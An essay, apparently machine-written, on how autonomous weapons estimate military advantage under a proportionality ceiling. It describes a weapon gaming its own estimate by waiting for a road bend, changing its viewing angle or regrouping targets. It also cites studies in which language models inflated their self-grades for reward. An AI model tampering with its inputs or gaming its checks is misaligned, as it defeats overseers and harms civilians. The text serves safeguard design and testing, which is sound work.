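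Noise can make an agent either reckless or too cautious. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), errors in a simulated planner's safety limits made it too cautious, while errors in its model of motion led it to break the limits repeatedly. The planner may have been too cautious because a path is acceptable only if every point on it passes, so random errors rule out good paths. A weapon needs only one variant of an attack to pass, so random errors could instead lead it to accept an attack it should reject.

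None of these experiments involved weapons, so applying their results to a harm ceiling is an inference. But the five-variant example doesn't depend on the experiments, because it follows from choosing the highest of several noisy scores.

### Raising the estimate

In a more serious failure, the weapon changes the information that the estimate depends on. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) calls this *reward function input tampering*, in which an agent manipulates the inputs so that its observed reward rests on inaccurate information about the world. It is a form of *specification gaming*, in which an agent meets the literal objective in a way the designer didn't intend. Training that rewards a high score can produce this behavior even if the weapon has no intention to deceive.

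Suppose the software values a lone tank at 5, a tank heading for the front at 7 and a tank in a group at 8. Attacking this tank would cause an expected harm of 3, so the attack passes if the estimate is at least 6. The weapon could get there in several ways:

- It waits until a bend in the road briefly points the tank towards the front, and the estimate rises to 7.
- It moves to a lower angle, from which two tractors behind the tank look like armoured vehicles, and the estimate rises to 8.
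- It regroups the targets by counting a distant tank as part of the same group, which also gives 8.

The true advantage is still 5 each time.

Waiting can also be right, because the harm really does fall if civilians leave, and the duty to take precautions may require the weapon to wait for that. But even a real increase in advantage can create a bad incentive. Suppose the tank will be worth 8 once it starts firing on friendly troops. A weapon that is rewarded for the advantage at the moment of attack gains 3 by letting the tank fire first. The attack is then under its ceiling, but friendly soldiers have been harmed in the meantime. The designer should therefore subtract from the reward any damage the enemy does while the weapon waits.

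*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* simulates a planning team whose advantage score rises with the authority that people delegate to the software. The simulated software didn't try to exploit this, but an agent trained on such a score would gain by getting people to delegate more.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested a simple version of the problem with two small language models on three tasks. When a model's grade for its own work determined its reward, inflating the grade earned more reward than attempting the task honestly. The models inflated their grades only when doing so raised their reward, so changing the incentive may help. The paper warns that more capable systems might exploit their evaluations even without that direct incentive.

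Using the same estimate as both the reward and the basis of the ceiling creates two incentives to overestimate advantage. Suppose the weapon can choose between a lawful attack, with a harm of 2 and a correctly estimated advantage of 6, and the excessive attack, which has an advantage of 5 that the weapon estimates as 6.5. The error puts the excessive attack within the ceiling and gives it a higher reward than the lawful one.

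### Keeping the estimate out of the weapon's control

The most direct remedy is an estimator that the weapon cannot influence. Headquarters could calculate the advantage from satellite images and reports by other units, and define the groups of targets before launch. But the weapon may be the only source of useful information, such as signs that a crew has abandoned its tank. A reasonable compromise would be to let the weapon's sensors lower an estimate at any time but raise it only if an independent source confirms the change.

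Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna studied several designs that reduce the incentive to tamper. One of them, according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), defines the objective on the agent's belief about the state rather than on its observations. A weapon whose map shows the bend would not believe that the tank had changed its destination, so it would gain nothing by waiting for the bend. How well this works depends on how accurate the weapon's beliefs are.

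The designer can also use separate models for the reward and the ceiling, which need different kinds of accuracy. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that, for rewards and costs in general, a reward estimate works as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate that is too low can make an unsafe action look safe. The model for the ceiling therefore needs to estimate the amount of advantage accurately as well as rank the actions correctly.

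In the choice between the two attacks, a separate ceiling model that correctly values the excessive attack at 5 would block it. If only the reward model were correct, the ceiling would allow the excessive attack, but the weapon would choose the lawful one. The weapon therefore chooses the excessive attack only if both models overestimate it. With independent errors of 30 per cent up or down, that happens a quarter of the time, instead of half the time with a single model. But models trained on the same officers' scores will probably share many errors, and sometimes there is no lawful attack to choose instead.

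*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but that each round brings a smaller improvement than the last.

### Safety margins and their cost

A designer can base the ceiling on a lower bound for the advantage instead of the mean. With a 30 per cent margin, the software multiplies every estimate by 0.7 before applying κ. The excessive attack then has a ceiling of 2.275 when the estimate is high and 1.225 when it is low. Both are below its harm of 3, so the attack never passes, however many variants the weapon tries.

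The margin also blocks some lawful attacks. An attack with a harm of 1.5 and a true advantage of 5 is clearly lawful under the toy rule, and without a margin it always passes. With the margin, the software refuses it whenever the estimate is low, which is half the time. A margin of 23 per cent would be enough to block every excessive attack, because reducing the highest possible estimate by 23 per cent (dividing it by 1.3) gives the true advantage, but the software would still refuse this lawful attack half the time.

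Real errors rarely have a known maximum. Suppose instead that they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the software subtracts a fixed margin from each estimate.

| Margin | Excessive attack passes, one variant | Five variants | 100 variants | Lawful attack refused, one variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 77% | almost 100% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 22% | 99% | 37% |
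| 3 | 0.4% | 2% | 32% | 75% |

A margin that looks safe for a single attack almost always fails if the weapon can search through 100 variants. A larger margin protects against this but also rules out most lawful attacks. Limiting the number of variants rules out fewer lawful attacks, but the designer has to keep the less harmful variants.

Margins can also increase with uncertainty. Yu and colleagues subtracted a larger amount from the scores of unusual answers. They detected these with a small network that predicted typical answers well and unusual ones badly. On the school mathematics problems, accuracy then fell only from 82.6 to 81.1 per cent as the search widened. On the difficult reasoning tasks, which were unlike the network's training data, it still fell from 18.5 to 11 per cent. A weapon's designer could likewise use a larger margin for unfamiliar targets, but the drop on the reasoning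 tasks is a reason not to rely on such a margin in a new kind of war.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost models and uses an upper bound on their estimates, which narrows the choice of policies. For advantage, an equally cautious method would use a low estimate from several models. If five models make independent errors of 30 per cent and the software uses the lowest estimate, a single excessive attack passes only 3 per cent of the time, and the lawful attack with a harm of 1.5 always passes. But a lawful attack with a harm of 2 would also pass only 3 per cent of the time. If the models all make the same errors, using five is no better than using one.

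The better approach is to set the margin using the decisions the optimiser makes. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) proposed margins based on randomly drawn data. When Thind and colleagues tested that method at its published setting, between 33 and 44 per cent of the chosen designs broke the true limit. Their own correction, fitted to errors in chosen designs, reduced this to between 7 and 10 per cent at the same cost.

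### Referral and a fixed cap

A margin makes the weapon refuse doubtful attacks, but it could refer them to a person instead. If the estimate m̂ is within 30 per cent of the true advantage, the true advantage lies between m̂/1.3 and m̂/0.7. The weapon attacks if the harm is below the ceiling for the lower value, refuses if it is above the ceiling for the higher value, and otherwise refers the decision to a person.

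| Attack | Estimate 3.5 (ceiling between 1.35 and 2.5) | Estimate 6.5 (ceiling between 2.5 and 4.64) |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive, harm 3 | refuse | refer |
| Lawful, harm 1.5 | refer | attack |

The weapon makes no mistake on its own here, and the person decides only the doubtful cases. But selection affects referrals too. With five variants, the person sees the excessive attack 97 per cent of the time, with a score of 6.5. The display should therefore show all five scores, because their average is a better estimate than the highest if the variants have the same true advantage. To reduce anchoring, the person should assess the advantage before seeing any score. If nobody can answer in time, the referral counts as a refusal.

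Adding a fixed absolute cap to the ratio limit mainly helps with very large errors in the advantage estimate. If someone types an advantage of 500 instead of 5, the ratio limit alone allows a harm of 250. A cap of 4 would prevent that and still allow attack C from the four-attack mission, which has a harm of 4 and an advantage of 20. However, it wouldn't stop the excessive attack with a harm of 3. A cap is a useful backstop because it needs no advantage estimate, but it can't replace a margin or a referral.

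### A reviewer's tests

A reviewer can start with paired scenarios that differ only in military advantage. For example, both could involve attacking a command post, with an expected harm of 3. Disabling the post is worth 5 if it has a backup communications system and 8 if it doesn't. With κ = 0.5, the weapon should attack only the post without a backup. If it attacks both or neither, either its advantage estimate or its harm limit doesn't reflect the difference.

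Other pairs of scenarios should keep the true advantage the same and change something the weapon controls, such as its viewing angle, how long it waits or how it groups the targets. The estimate should not change. The reviewer can also repeat each scenario with one, five and 100 variants of the attack and check whether the chosen attack's score rises with the number of variants even though its true advantage doesn't.

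A rescaling check can reveal hidden constants. If the reviewer multiplies every advantage by 10 and divides κ by 10, every ceiling stays the same, and so should every decision. If some decisions change, the software probably contains a number in the old units, such as a margin of 1.5, a minimum advantage or a weight on harm in the reward. If the reviewer then multiplies only the advantages by 10, the ceilings should rise tenfold unless a fixed cap limits them.

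In a stale-plan check, the reviewer replays a mission after changing the commander's plan. In the earlier example, a command post was worth 8 before an assault and 2 without one. The reviewer cancels the assault and sends the update on time, late or not at all. The weapon should use the new value as soon as it arrives, or a cautious default if the old value expires first. In one replay, the reviewer should send the update after the weapon has fired but while it can still divert the missile, because the duty to stop an excessive attack still applies. The estimate should also be lower when the intelligence is old. Schmitt and Schauss contrast live video of a commander entering a building with a source's report from several days earlier.

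A panel of officers and lawyers should judge the attacks that the weapon chose in simulation, because the chemical plant experiments showed that testing on random targets isn't enough. Some randomly selected attacks should be mixed in, without the panel knowing which are which. Thind and colleagues tested each margin on 300 new problems and accepted it if at most 19 of the chosen solutions broke the true limit, a rule intended to keep the failure rate below 12 per cent. That rate would be far too high for excessive attacks. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the chosen attacks are excessive, the panel would have to review 299 of them and find none excessive. Panel members may also disagree, whereas Thind and colleagues could check each answer with a simulator. The result would apply only to the kinds of mission and the planning software used in the test.

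A reviewer can detect manipulation from the logs if they record the estimate when the weapon first detected the target, every later change and the reason for it. The excessive attack needs an estimate of 6 to go ahead. If the weapon repeatedly waits and then fires just after the estimate reaches a threshold like this, the reviewer should check with independent sources whether anything relevant had changed. If the tank had really joined an attack, other units would probably have reported it.

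Armed forces can also compare estimates with later assessments of what the attacks achieved. One failed strike doesn't show that its estimate was wrong, because a strike with a 60 per cent chance of success fails four times in ten. But over several hundred such strikes, a success rate of 40 per cent would show that the estimates were too high. The comparison has to cover every strike the weapon carried out, not just the ones that attracted attention. Even then, it can't show what the refused attacks would have achieved.

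These outcomes should not decide whether a past attack was lawful. To judge that, a separate assessor should see only the information available before the attack and decide whether a reasonable commander could have anticipated the advantage. The outcomes do matter for future attacks, because once a state knows that its software overestimates the advantage of the attacks it chooses, it can hardly claim that relying on the uncorrected estimates is reasonable.
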